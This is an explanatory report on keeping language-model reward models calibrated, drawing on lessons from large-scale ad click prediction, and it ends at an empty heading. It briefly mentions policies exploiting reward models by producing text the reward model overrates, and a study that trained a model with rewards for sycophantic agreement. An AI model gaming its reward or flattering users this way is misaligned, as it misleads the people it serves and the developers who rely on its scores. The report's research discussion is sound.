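# What large-scale click prediction teaches about keeping reward models calibrated

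## What click predictors and reward models estimate

Click prediction means estimating how likely a person is to click on an ad shown on a web page. An ad's click-through rate (CTR) is the share of its displays that lead to a click, and its predicted CTR is a model's estimate of the probability that a single display will lead to one. Search engines that charge advertisers by the click need these estimates to decide which ads to show and what to charge.

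A reward model does a related job for language models. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number representing the response's quality. Developers use the number to pick the best of several responses, or to train the language model, then called the policy, to write better ones. The training method built around reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

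Click predictors and reward models both turn records of human behaviour into scores, and software acts on those scores without a person looking at each one. Advertising engineers have years of practice in keeping click predictions calibrated, so that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, while users, ads and their own systems change. How much of that practice carries over to reward models depends on what each kind of model estimates and how its estimates are used.

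### From a search query to a logged click

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt et al., 2013) describes Google's pipeline for search ads. When a user types a query, the system gathers candidate ads whose advertisers chose matching keywords. A model estimates the probability that the user will click each ad if it appears. An auction combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids to determine whether the ads appear, in what order, and how much advertisers pay per click. The system then logs each ad shown as a training example, labeled 1 if the user clicked it and 0 if not.

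The 2013 model was a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature of the query and the ad by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum z through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability p. The training loss is −log p after a click and −log(1 − p) after a non-click. Each example moves the weights in proportion to the gap between prediction and outcome. If the model predicts 5%, a click raises the prediction in proportion to 0.95 and a non-click lowers it in proportion to 0.05. These updates cancel out exactly when 5% of such displays lead to a click, which is why the loss tends to produce predictions that are right on average.

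Google later replaced the regression with a neural network but kept the logistic loss. In *On the Factory Floor*, Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022) report a model with billions of weights that trains on more than 100 billion logged examples in chronological order and answers well over 100,000 requests a second. In their example, one shop's ad for the query "yarn for sale" might have a predicted CTR of 15.3% and another's 10.4%. General knowledge of language would be enough to tell that both ads are relevant, but would probably not be enough to predict those two rates, which also change over time. They note that predictions that are right on average can still be wrong for individual ads, and that these individual errors harm the auction.

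The first search-ad auctions made no use of predictions. GoTo, which introduced them in 1997, ranked ads by bid alone and charged each advertiser its own bid. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction*, recount how advertisers outbid one another by a cent at a time until one gave up and dropped its bid sharply, after which the climb began again. In 2002 Google started ranking ads by bid multiplied by a quality score, at first simply the predicted probability of a click, and charging each advertiser the smallest bid that would have kept its place. This format, the generalized second-price auction, became the industry standard. Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, gives the rule for the price:

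price per click = (next ad's bid × next ad's predicted CTR) ÷ own predicted CTR

Suppose two ads compete for a single slot. Ad A's advertiser bids $2.00 per click, and 5% of users would click the ad. Ad B's advertiser bids $3.00 per click, and 3% would click. The table shows the auction's outcome with correct predictions and with predictions 20% too high.

| Predictions | Score of A | Score of B | Winner | Price per click | Revenue from 1,000 displays |
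|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 10.0¢ | 9.0¢ | A | $1.80 | $90 |
| B 20% too high | 10.0¢ | 10.8¢ | B | $2.78 | $83 |
| A 20% too high | 12.0¢ | 9.0¢ | A | $1.50 | $75 |
| Both 20% too high | 12.0¢ | 10.8¢ | A | $1.80 | $90 |

When the prediction for B is too high, the wrong ad wins. Users click 30 times instead of 50, and the search engine earns less even though the price per click rises by more than half. When the prediction for A is too high, the right ad still wins, but its advertiser pays too little per click because the price is divided by A's predicted CTR. If both predictions are off by the same factor, the errors cancel out, unless something else in the decision does not scale with the predictions. Anil and colleagues point out that ad systems often show no ad at all, so an ad's estimated value has to be right relative to showing nothing as well as relative to other ads.

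Today's auction is more complex. According to Google's help page *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, an advertiser still pays the minimum needed to clear certain thresholds and beat the competitor immediately below, but ad quality now depends on ad relevance and the landing page as well as expected CTR. Google also says that the winner may pay more when its ad has a wide lead over the next one.

### From a labelled pair to a trained policy

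Most reward models rely on human comparisons, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even though no one can write down a formula for a good answer. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Some interfaces let annotators indicate degrees of preference, which developers usually reduce to a binary label before training. The label is relative. Lambert notes that both responses may be wrong, in which case the annotator has marked the less wrong one.

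To learn from such pairs, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, a) is the score of response a to prompt x, then

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. In training, the reward model scores the two responses separately. The loss for the pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule assigns to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. A model trained this way is a preference reward model.

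This is the loss from click prediction, applied to the difference between two scores. Adding five points to every response to the same prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels don't determine how scores should compare across prompts. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *CharacterFlywheel* when they used low average scores to find difficult prompts. Longer conversations received systematically lower scores, and the selection filled up with role-play.

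Developers can also train a reward model without comparisons. A user-signal reward model estimates the probability that a user takes some action after a response, such as giving it a thumbs-up. It learns from single responses labeled 0 or 1, as a click model does, and developers can check its estimates against what users did.

The simplest way to use either kind of reward model is best-of-n: draw n responses from the policy, score them all, and keep the highest-scoring one. A developer can do this while serving users, or can collect the best responses and train the policy to imitate them. Nie and colleagues do the latter, which they call rejection sampling, but they add the best response to the training set only if its score reaches a fixed threshold. Shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount doesn't change which response is best, but it can change whether that response reaches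 the threshold, much as a shared error in predicted CTR can change whether any ad appears.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy directly. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Because the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data, developers usually subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model, often the policy as it stood before this stage. The quantity that training maximizes is then

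average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. The coefficient β sets the strength of this KL penalty. For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes the whole expression gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(r/β). Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with scores one point apart, and set β to 0.5. The optimal policy prefers the better-scored one by a factor of about 7. If the reward model exaggerates and puts them two points apart, the factor is about 55. Scores that are too spread out therefore act like a weaker penalty, even when they rank every response correctly.

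### Two production systems at Meta

Published accounts of reward models under live traffic are rare, and this report returns often to two from Meta. The older, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), describes P[Love], a user-signal reward model built for the Meta AI chatbot. Users can press on a message and leave a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. P[Love] estimates the probability of a heart from the response and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Han and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained it on a million examples, in which they raised the share of hearts to 10%. Without a correction, a response with a true probability of 0.1% gets a prediction of about 10%. (Google also drops some non-clicks to save computation, but gives the rest a correspondingly larger weight, which keeps the predictions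 unbiased.) Meta used P[Love] to forecast how users would react to new versions of the chatbot, and as a reward in training alongside separate preference reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training combined best-of-4 selection with a KL penalty. Meta then compared three policies, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on P[Love], in an A/B test, which assigns live users to versions at random. Each version received at least a million prompts.

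CharacterFlywheel is the process Nie and colleagues used to develop the language models behind Meta's social chatbots, AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It ran for 15 model generations from January 2024 to April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. In each cycle, the team collected conversations with the current model, had annotators compare how engaging responses were, retrained the reward models, trained a new policy, and tested candidates offline before release. After the launch, the team also ran a seven-day A/B test of each new generation to measure how regularly users engaged with the characters and how much active users engaged. The main reward came from Bradley-Terry preference models with 70 billion parameters. The team also built user-signal models for five actions, including giving a thumbs-up and continuing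 the conversation within ten minutes. It found these models too easy to exploit as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, but kept two as additional scores for rejection sampling.

### Differences that decide what can transfer

Every ad display produces a click label at no extra cost, so ad platforms collect billions of them. Laboratories buy preference labels by the thousand. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, puts a small one at about $500,000, and warns that teams may have to discard much of the early data. Preference labels also go out of date, because they are most useful when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, and every round of training produces a new model. The expense and short useful life of these labels limit how finely laboratories can check a reward model. Distinguishing a 20% error in a predicted rate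 from chance takes roughly 100 positive events. That means about 1,900 displays for an ad with a CTR of 5%, but about 100,000 chatbot messages if users heart 0.1% of them. When a preference model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, detecting an error of five percentage points takes about 340 labelled pairs. A laboratory can afford that once, but checking 200 combinations of language and task takes nearly 70,000 pairs, and the results may not hold for the next policy. User-signal models avoid most of the labelling cost, but they are still slow to check when the signal is rare.

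An ad system also chooses among ads that advertisers have written, so a prediction that is too high can at worst promote the wrong ad. Advertisers do adapt to what wins, but they do it by hand and pay for every click. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever text scores well, including text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The policy can therefore learn to repeatedly produce text that the reward model overrates, even if no existing response would have exposed the error. Best-of-n is closer to advertising because selecting a response does not change the policy that generates the candidates. Methods from the ad auction should therefore carry over more easily to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning, at least until developers train on the winning responses and repeat the cycle.

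Click predictions can be checked against observed events. If a model predicts 5% for a large group of displays and 3% of them lead to clicks, the model was wrong. In an auction that charges by the click, those events are also what advertisers pay for. A preference label records one person's judgment of two texts and is a proxy for a quality that nobody observes directly. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs, a reward model trained on single labels agreed with a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time and with unanimous verdicts about 71% of the time. The model was the same in both tests, so part of its apparent error came from the labels. Hearts and thumbs-up are events like clicks, and their predicted rates can be checked in the same way. But Meta wanted satisfied users, and a heart is only a sign of satisfaction that people often give as they close a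 conversation. A user-signal model can predict hearts perfectly and still be a poor guide to which answer served the user better.

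## What calibration means for a probability and for a preference score

A click model is calibrated if users click 5% of the displays for which it predicts 5%, and likewise for every other value it predicts. Richardson and Pospisil (2021), in *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it*, write this condition as p̂ = Pr(Y | p̂), where p̂ is the predicted probability and Y is the event. They also show that a perfectly calibrated model can be useless. If 10% of all email is spam, a filter that gives every message a 10% chance of being spam is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish spam from other email. A good model is also sharp, meaning its predictions move away from the overall average when the outcomes do.

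### Measures of calibration and measures of ranking

The quickest check is the calibration ratio, the average predicted probability divided by the observed frequency. A ratio of 1.2 means that predictions are 20% too high on average. Since overestimates on some ads can cancel underestimates on others, engineers also compute the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency there, and average the absolute differences, weighting each bin b by its share of the n examples:

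ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |observed frequency in b − average prediction in b|

Log loss is the click model's training loss averaged over test data. It penalizes both poor calibration and lack of sharpness, and no prediction has a lower expected log loss than the true probability. But it also depends on how common the event is. Predicting 4% for every ad gives a log loss of 0.168 if the overall CTR is 4%, while predicting 0.1% for every chatbot message gives 0.008 if users heart 0.1% of them, even though neither prediction distinguishes one case from another. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) therefore uses normalized entropy, which divides the model's log loss by the log loss of always predicting the average CTR. A model that always predicts the average scores 1, and a better model scores lower.

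Calibration is different from ranking quality. The usual measure of ranking quality for click models is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen display with a click has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen display without one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the predictions.

Suppose a platform shows three ads equally often, and users click them 2%, 4% and 6% of the time. The table compares four models on so many displays that sampling noise is negligible.

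| Model | Predictions | Calibration ratio | ECE (percentage points) | Log loss | Normalized entropy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2%, 4%, 6% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.164 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Doubled | 4%, 8%, 12% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.178 | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| Constant | 4%, 4%, 4% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.168 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 6%, 4%, 2% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.180 | 1.07 | 0.38 |

The doubled model ranks the ads perfectly, so it has the same AUC as the correct model. But its normalized entropy is worse than that of a model that ignores the ads. Halving its predictions would fully correct them without changing the AUC. The reversed model has a perfect calibration ratio even though it puts the ads in the wrong order. Even the correct model reaches an AUC of only 0.62 and cuts the log loss by only 2%, because whether a particular display gets a click is mostly chance. Small improvements in these measures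 can therefore matter. Facebook's engineers gained just over 3% by combining decision trees with logistic regression, and they considered this significant for the whole system.

ECE works poorly for rare events. A model that predicts hearts at 0.2% when the true rate is 0.1% has an ECE of only 0.1 percentage points, even though it predicts twice the true rate, a calibration ratio of 2. Absolute errors are easier to interpret for preferences, where probabilities lie between 50% and 100%. ECE is also biased upward on small samples because it averages absolute differences, so chance errors don't cancel out. With ten bins of 100 pairs each, a perfectly calibrated preference model would typically show an ECE of three to four percentage points.

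### Calibrated gaps between scores

A Bradley-Terry reward model produces a probability only when it compares two responses. That probability is σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. The model is calibrated if people choose the higher-scored response in 70% of the pairs for which σ(gap) is 70%, and if the same match holds at other gaps.

A score gap of 0.85 predicts 70% agreement, since σ(0.85) = 0.70. Suppose people agree with the model on only 60% of such pairs. The gap that predicts 60% is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405, so the developer should multiply the model's gap by 0.405 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.48. If the same factor fits gaps of every size, the developer can calibrate the model by multiplying every score by 0.48. A gap of 2 would then predict 72% agreement instead of 88%. Multiplying by a positive number never changes which score is higher, so pairwise accuracy, the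 share of pairs in which the response people chose has the higher score, stays the same, and a benchmark that reports only accuracy can't reveal this kind of error.

The ad engineers' measures need some adjustment for pairs. Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so if an evaluator always computes the probability that the first response wins, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this by including each pair in both orders with opposite labels. The average prediction and the observed frequency are then both exactly 50%, so the calibration ratio, the simplest check in advertising, is always 1, however bad the model. The ratio is useful only if the order has some meaning. For instance, if the first response always comes from a newer policy, the ratio compares the predicted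 win rate with the observed one. Normalized entropy still works for pairs in both orders, where it is the log loss divided by 0.693, the loss of always predicting 50%.

The result also depends on which pairs the evaluator uses and whose choices serve as labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration relative to a reference distribution of comparisons and notes that it may fail on comparisons selected differently. A reward model calibrated on last month's responses may therefore be miscalibrated on responses from the policy it trains. As an example of how labels matter, one of Meta's reward models agreed with single annotators about 60% of the time and with unanimous verdicts about 71% of the time. If its average prediction were 65% on both test sets, it would look overconfident on the first and underconfident on the second.

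### What comparisons leave undetermined

Developers can estimate the factor of 0.48 from labelled pairs, because the logistic function ties each gap to a specific rate of agreement. They can't estimate the level of the scores this way, because adding any number c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to every score for that prompt doesn't change the gaps, and so doesn't change the training loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves this and concludes that developers shouldn't read a raw score as an absolute measure of value. A score of 3 for an answer about tax law and a score of 1 for a poem don't imply that the answer is better, even if the model correctly predicts every comparison between two answers or two poems.

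The network still outputs a value for c(x), which depends on its starting weights and on how it generalizes between prompts. That value may vary with superficial features such as the length of the conversation.

This causes trouble when developers train several reward models and treat disagreement between their scores as uncertainty. Suppose one model gives two responses scores of 0.2 and 1.2, and another gives them 3.2 and 4.2. Both predict a 73% preference for the second response, yet their scores for it have a standard deviation of 2.1. *RewardUQ* counters this by adding a training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls each pair's average towards zero. This gives the models' scores a common level, but that level doesn't indicate quality, because two terrible answers to one prompt and two excellent answers to another both end up centred near zero.

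More informative labels could determine the level. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes improving label quality by asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Under its assumptions, such pairs differ more in quality on average than two responses to the same prompt, so annotators judge them more reliably. These comparisons also depend on the difference in c(x) between the two prompts, which is exactly the information that ordinary pairs lack. However, annotators can say which of two poems is better, but someone would have to write down a standard before they could say whether a poem is better than a piece of tax advice.

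### How well calibrated reward models are

Published measurements of calibration vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *RewardUQ* trained models on about 62,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a known better and worse response. For base models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, all the methods had an ECE below 0.1, or ten percentage points. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%. The paper had first looked for settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data, so a reward model not tuned for calibration may do worse.

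*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also uses RewardBench, but has its models rate single responses and checks the predicted probabilities that a response is bad, normal or good. The general-purpose language model Qwen-2.5-32B had an accuracy of 70% and an ECE of 27%, while the best model trained with the paper's method had an accuracy of 91% and an ECE of 5%. These ECEs are for three quality levels, so they aren't comparable with ECEs for pairs, even on the same benchmark.

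Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined how closely accuracy and calibration are related in reward models from RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four candidate responses. They calculated each candidate's predicted chance of being the best as e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four, where r is a candidate's reward score. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence tracks correctness less well in mathematics than for qualities that vary by degree, because a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

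They also prove that calibration on pairs doesn't imply calibration on the best of several responses, or the reverse. Suppose half of all users rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, so a reward model that gives all three the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. But it also predicts that a third of users prefer B to both other responses, and no user does.

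Neither *RewardUQ* nor Thies et al. trained a policy to test whether better calibration leads to better results, and both leave that for future work. We can still reason about each use of a reward model from its definition.

### Which uses depend on calibration

The table shows which errors in a score change the outcome of each use. It assumes that the developer leaves all other settings alone.

| Use | Constant added to all scores for one prompt | All scores multiplied by one factor | Spacing distorted, order intact |
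|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Group-normalized reinforcement learning | No effect | No effect | Changes the updates |
| KL-penalized reinforcement learning | No effect | Same as a different β | Changes the policy |
| Weighted sum of rewards | No effect | Same as a different weight | Changes the trade-off |
| Threshold on a gap | No effect | Changes what passes | Changes what passes |
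| Threshold on one score | Changes what passes | Changes what passes | Changes what passes |
| Ranking prompts by average score | Changes the ranking | No effect | Can change the ranking |

Best-of-n needs only the right order within each prompt. A developer could double the scores, cube them, or apply a different increasing function for every prompt, and the same response would win. (The winner is also likely to be overrated, which is a separate problem.) Online direct preference optimization (online DPO) also uses only the order. The reward model picks the best and worst of several fresh responses, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Calibration matters when a developer needs to know how much better the winner is, for example to decide whether drawing 16 responses rather than 4 is worth the extra compute. Richardson and Pospisil note the same distinction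 in advertising, where ranking ads by their chance of a click doesn't require calibration but calculating the expected number of clicks does.

Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores in ways that depend on the algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable. With both steps, adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number, such as 0.48, changes nothing, but distorted spacing between scores still affects training. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the reward model overrates the best response and gives it 9 instead of 3, the results are −0.85, −0.57,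 −0.28 and 1.70. The order is the same, but training now makes the response that scored 2 less probable instead of more probable.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information from a calibrated model. When the scores of four responses differ by hundredths of a point, the model predicts that people would hardly care which one they get. Normalization stretches these differences until they count as much as differences of several points on another prompt.

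Some evidence suggests that the spacing between scores is useful. In an A/B test at Meta, Nie and colleagues compared two policies trained from the same starting point and data. The one trained with GRPO raised the breadth of engagement by 1.52% over the one trained with online DPO. They think this is probably because GRPO uses the scores of all the responses, which gives a finer signal. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the test is only weak evidence that spacing helps.

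With a KL penalty and no normalization, the effect of a wrong scale can be derived exactly. At the optimal policy π for one prompt, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another gains nothing, which requires

r(a) − β log(π(a) ÷ ref(a)) = the same constant for every response a

and leads to the optimum described earlier:

π(a) = ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now replace r with k × r + c. The factor e^(c/β) appears in every term and in Z, so it cancels. What remains is e^(k × r/β), which is what a correct reward would give with a coefficient of β ÷ k. In the example above the gaps were 2.1 times too large, so a developer who sets β to 0.1 is really training with 0.048.

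Calibration also gives β a concrete meaning. Suppose the reference policy assigns two responses equal probability and 60% of people prefer the first. With calibrated scores and β = 1, the optimal policy writes the first response 60% of the time, matching people's choices. With β = 0.1, it writes the first about 58 times as often as the second. Real training stops well short of the optimum but moves toward it.

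Developers usually choose β by trying several values and looking at the resulting policies, so a uniform error in scale does little harm because they compensate for it unknowingly. But if a newly trained reward model has wider gaps than the one for which the team tuned β, keeping the old value unintentionally weakens the penalty relative to the reward. The error can also differ between kinds of prompts. If the gaps are right for coding but twice as large as they should be for role-play, β is effectively halved for role-play. The policy then drifts further from the reference model on those prompts, and no single β can be right for both kinds.

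Adding several rewards together makes their scales matter even for best-of-n. Suppose response A leads response B by 0.85 on helpfulness and trails by 0.5 on safety, and both rewards have a weight of 1. A wins by 0.35. If the calibrated helpfulness gap is 0.405, A should lose by about 0.1, so the wrong response wins even though each reward model ranks the two correctly.

When a reward combines a preference score with a predicted probability, the weight on the probability makes sense only for the scale on which the team tuned it. Meta's P[Love] model was trained on data in which hearts were a hundred times more common than in real use, so two responses with true probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% get predictions of about 10% and 18%. At a weight of 0.3, the uncorrected predictions put the responses 0.025 apart in the total reward, while corrected ones would put them 0.0003 apart. Ad systems face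 the same issue whenever one model's output feeds another. In an example from Richardson and Pospisil, a spam filter uses another model's estimate of whether an email is important. When those estimates become too high, the filter lets more spam through, even though the order of the emails hasn't changed.

A threshold on the gap between two scores, such as "ask a person when the two best responses are less than 0.4 apart", needs the right scale but no particular level. A threshold on a single score, such as "block any response that scores below 1", needs both the right scale and the right level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score isn't the probability that a response is correct, and that routing and safety filters need an added step that converts scores into calibrated probabilities. Fitting that step requires labels for single responses,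 such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable", because ordinary preference pairs contain no information about the level.

### Scores on different prompts

Ad auctions don't usually compare ads for different queries, but developers of language models often want to compare scores across prompts, for example to find the prompts their policy handles badly. When Nie and colleagues picked the prompts with the lowest average scores, role-play and romantic conversations were over-represented by a factor of four because the reward model was biased against long conversations.

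They switched to the variance of the scores among several responses to the same prompt, reasoning that hard prompts produce a wider spread of good and bad answers. Any constant c(x) cancels out of a variance, so this removes the fault, but the selection now depends on the scale of the scores. If the reward model's score gaps are twice as large as they should be for one kind of conversation, the variances there are four times as large as they should be, and the selection favors that kind. Variance also misses prompts on which the policy fails every time, since uniformly bad answers have similar scores.

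Another option is to train on labels that rate each response on an absolute scale. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built reward models from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They used a language model to classify each user's next message by what it implied about the previous response, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. In a preliminary sample, about 82% of these messages contained no clear feedback and only 1% were positive. After filtering, 186,000 examples remained, with labels from 1 to 4. The resulting model, WildReward, estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected rating for a single response.

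Peng and colleagues tested whether larger gaps between these scores go with more reliable choices. On a benchmark with known better responses, the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters were right on 77% and 78% of all pairs. Accuracy rose to 87% on the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of the total, which implies that it was only around 67% to 70% on the rest. A developer could send those remaining pairs to a stronger model or a person. WildReward's ECE was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an existing reward model. But Peng and colleagues calculated WildReward's ECE after using half of the data to fit a curve that converts gaps into probabilities. The low figure therefore shows that the gaps are easy to convert, but not that they were calibrated beforehand.

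The WildReward paper tests whether scores are comparable across prompts by computing the AUC over 948 single responses from held-out conversations, each labelled positive or negative from the user's reaction. WildReward did clearly better than several reward models trained on preference pairs. This is what we would expect if preference pairs don't set a common score level across prompts, but the test favours WildReward, because its training labels came from the same collection and nearly the same labelling process. Nie and colleagues also found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied strongly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the type of use alone, ignoring the quality of the response. Such a model can have a high AUC across prompts, and even be calibrated, without being any better at choosing between two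 answers to the same prompt.

Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train a policy with online DPO. The policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used ArmoRM instead. Online DPO uses only the order of responses within each prompt, so WildReward's advantage can't come from better calibration or from scores that are comparable across prompts.

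### Reward calibration and the policy's own confidence

A calibrated reward model correctly predicts how often people prefer one response to another, whereas a calibrated policy is right 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence in its answers. Calibrating the reward model doesn't calibrate the policy. If people prefer confident answers, a calibrated reward model will predict that preference accurately, and a policy trained on its scores will learn to sound confident. To make a policy's stated confidence accurate, training needs a reward designed for that purpose, such as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the confidence the policy states and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy that is right 70% of the time earns 0.79 on average by stating 70%, and only 0.70 by claiming certainty. There is still little evidence on how much an ordinary flawed reward damages a policy's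 calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities it gave to its chosen answers was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model, a difference well within chance (p-value 0.38). The original model already tended to resist the planted answers, and Sahoo expects that longer training might have had a larger effect.

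## Monitoring calibration over time and across slices of the data

A click model that is calibrated in September may make predictions that are 20% too high by December, because users and ads have changed. Its predictions may also be right on average but wrong in every country. Ad engineers therefore measure calibration continuously, and separately on many slices, which are parts of the data defined by a property such as country or page layout. These measurements are nearly free because users' clicks supply the labels. A laboratory monitoring a preference reward model this way has to pay for human labels each time, and those labels describe responses that the next policy may no longer produce.

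### Testing on each example before training on it

The textbook way to test a model is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure the errors on the part set aside. If the data change over time, this test is too easy. The held-out examples come from the same weeks as the training examples, whereas a deployed model always has to predict what happens next. McMahan and colleagues describe how Google avoided the problem in 2013 with progressive validation, which uses every example first as a test and then for training:

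1. The logs deliver a new example, consisting of an ad display and a label for whether the user clicked.
2. The current model, which has never seen this example, predicts the probability of a click.
3. The system records the prediction next to the label and adds both to that hour's totals, overall and for each slice.
4. The training algorithm updates the model's weights.

Making a prediction before each update adds almost no computation, because the update depends on the gap between the prediction and the label. The method also lets engineers use all of the data for both testing and training, which helps because the improvements they look for are often tiny and only show up clearly in very large samples. Anil and colleagues report that Google still used this method in 2022.

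### Comparing models on the same data

An hourly series of log losses is hard to interpret on its own, because log loss also depends on how common clicks are. Click rates differ between countries and queries, and the mix of both changes through the day, so the loss rises and falls even if the model gets no better or worse.

McMahan and colleagues measured each new model's percentage difference from a baseline. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 0.1640 in the morning and 0.1940 in the evening, while the new model has 0.1632 and 0.1930. Both models' losses are about 18% higher in the evening, but the new model's loss is about 0.5% lower than the baseline's both times. The comparison only works if both models score the same examples.

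The effect is large on public data too. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (Isik, Fahrbach and colleagues, 2025) trained five click models of three designs on 24 days of logs from the advertising company Criteo. Each model's loss varied far more over the 24 days than it differed from the other models' losses, and all five losses rose and fell together. Subtracting the loss of one reference model removed much of the variation.

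Engineers need an absolute measure of calibration as well as a relative measure of loss, because a relative loss can't reveal a fault that affects both models. If a logging error drops a tenth of all clicks, both models are scored against the same wrong labels, and the difference between their losses barely changes. The calibration ratio does change, because predictions that were right the day before are now 11% above the recorded frequency.

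### Errors that cancel out in the average

A new model can improve the overall loss while getting worse for some users. If its loss falls by 2% in a country with 60% of the traffic and rises by 2% in a country with the other 40%, the overall loss still falls by about 0.4%. McMahan and colleagues therefore broke their measures down by country, query topic, page layout and other properties. Because there are hundreds of useful breakdowns, they built a tool that displays models as rows and slices as columns. Each column's width reflects the slice's traffic, and each cell's color shows how far the model is from the baseline. They also judged calibration across slices, aiming for predictions that match observed click rates under many partitions of the data, with correction functions for individual slices.

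Average measures can miss errors on individual examples, even with many slices. Anil and colleagues found that training the same network twice on the same data can produce two models that are equally accurate on average but disagree about individual ads. They measure the disagreement by dividing the absolute difference between the two predictions by their mean and averaging over examples. Predictions of 4.5% and 5.5% for one ad differ by 20% on this measure, and the average for deep networks in their system reached that level. Two such models would select different ads, yet progressive validation might not distinguish them. Using a smoother activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) brought the average below 10%. Measuring the disagreement requires training a second model but doesn't need labels, which makes it attractive for reward models.

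### How quickly click models go out of date

Anil and colleagues call click data "highly non-stationary". Unlike a correct translation, a click-through rate can change over time, so their models keep training as new examples arrive. The team also limits how far back the training data go, since older examples are less relevant to future predictions and Google has more data than it can usefully process.

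In a 2014 paper, Facebook's engineers measured the decay by training models on one day of data and testing them on each of the next six days. Normalized entropy got worse as the delay grew. Training daily instead of weekly lowered it by about 1%, roughly a third of the gain from combining decision trees with logistic regression. Since the trees can take many hours to build, the engineers proposed rebuilding them every day or two and updating the logistic regression almost continuously.

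Part of the change comes from new kinds of traffic. Isik and colleagues sorted the Criteo examples into 15,000 clusters and found that some had hardly any data until the last few days and then grew quickly, while others shrank. A model can't have learned much about a slice that barely existed when it was trained, and if the slice is still small, any miscalibration there won't show up in the overall average.

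### Meta's reward models on later batches

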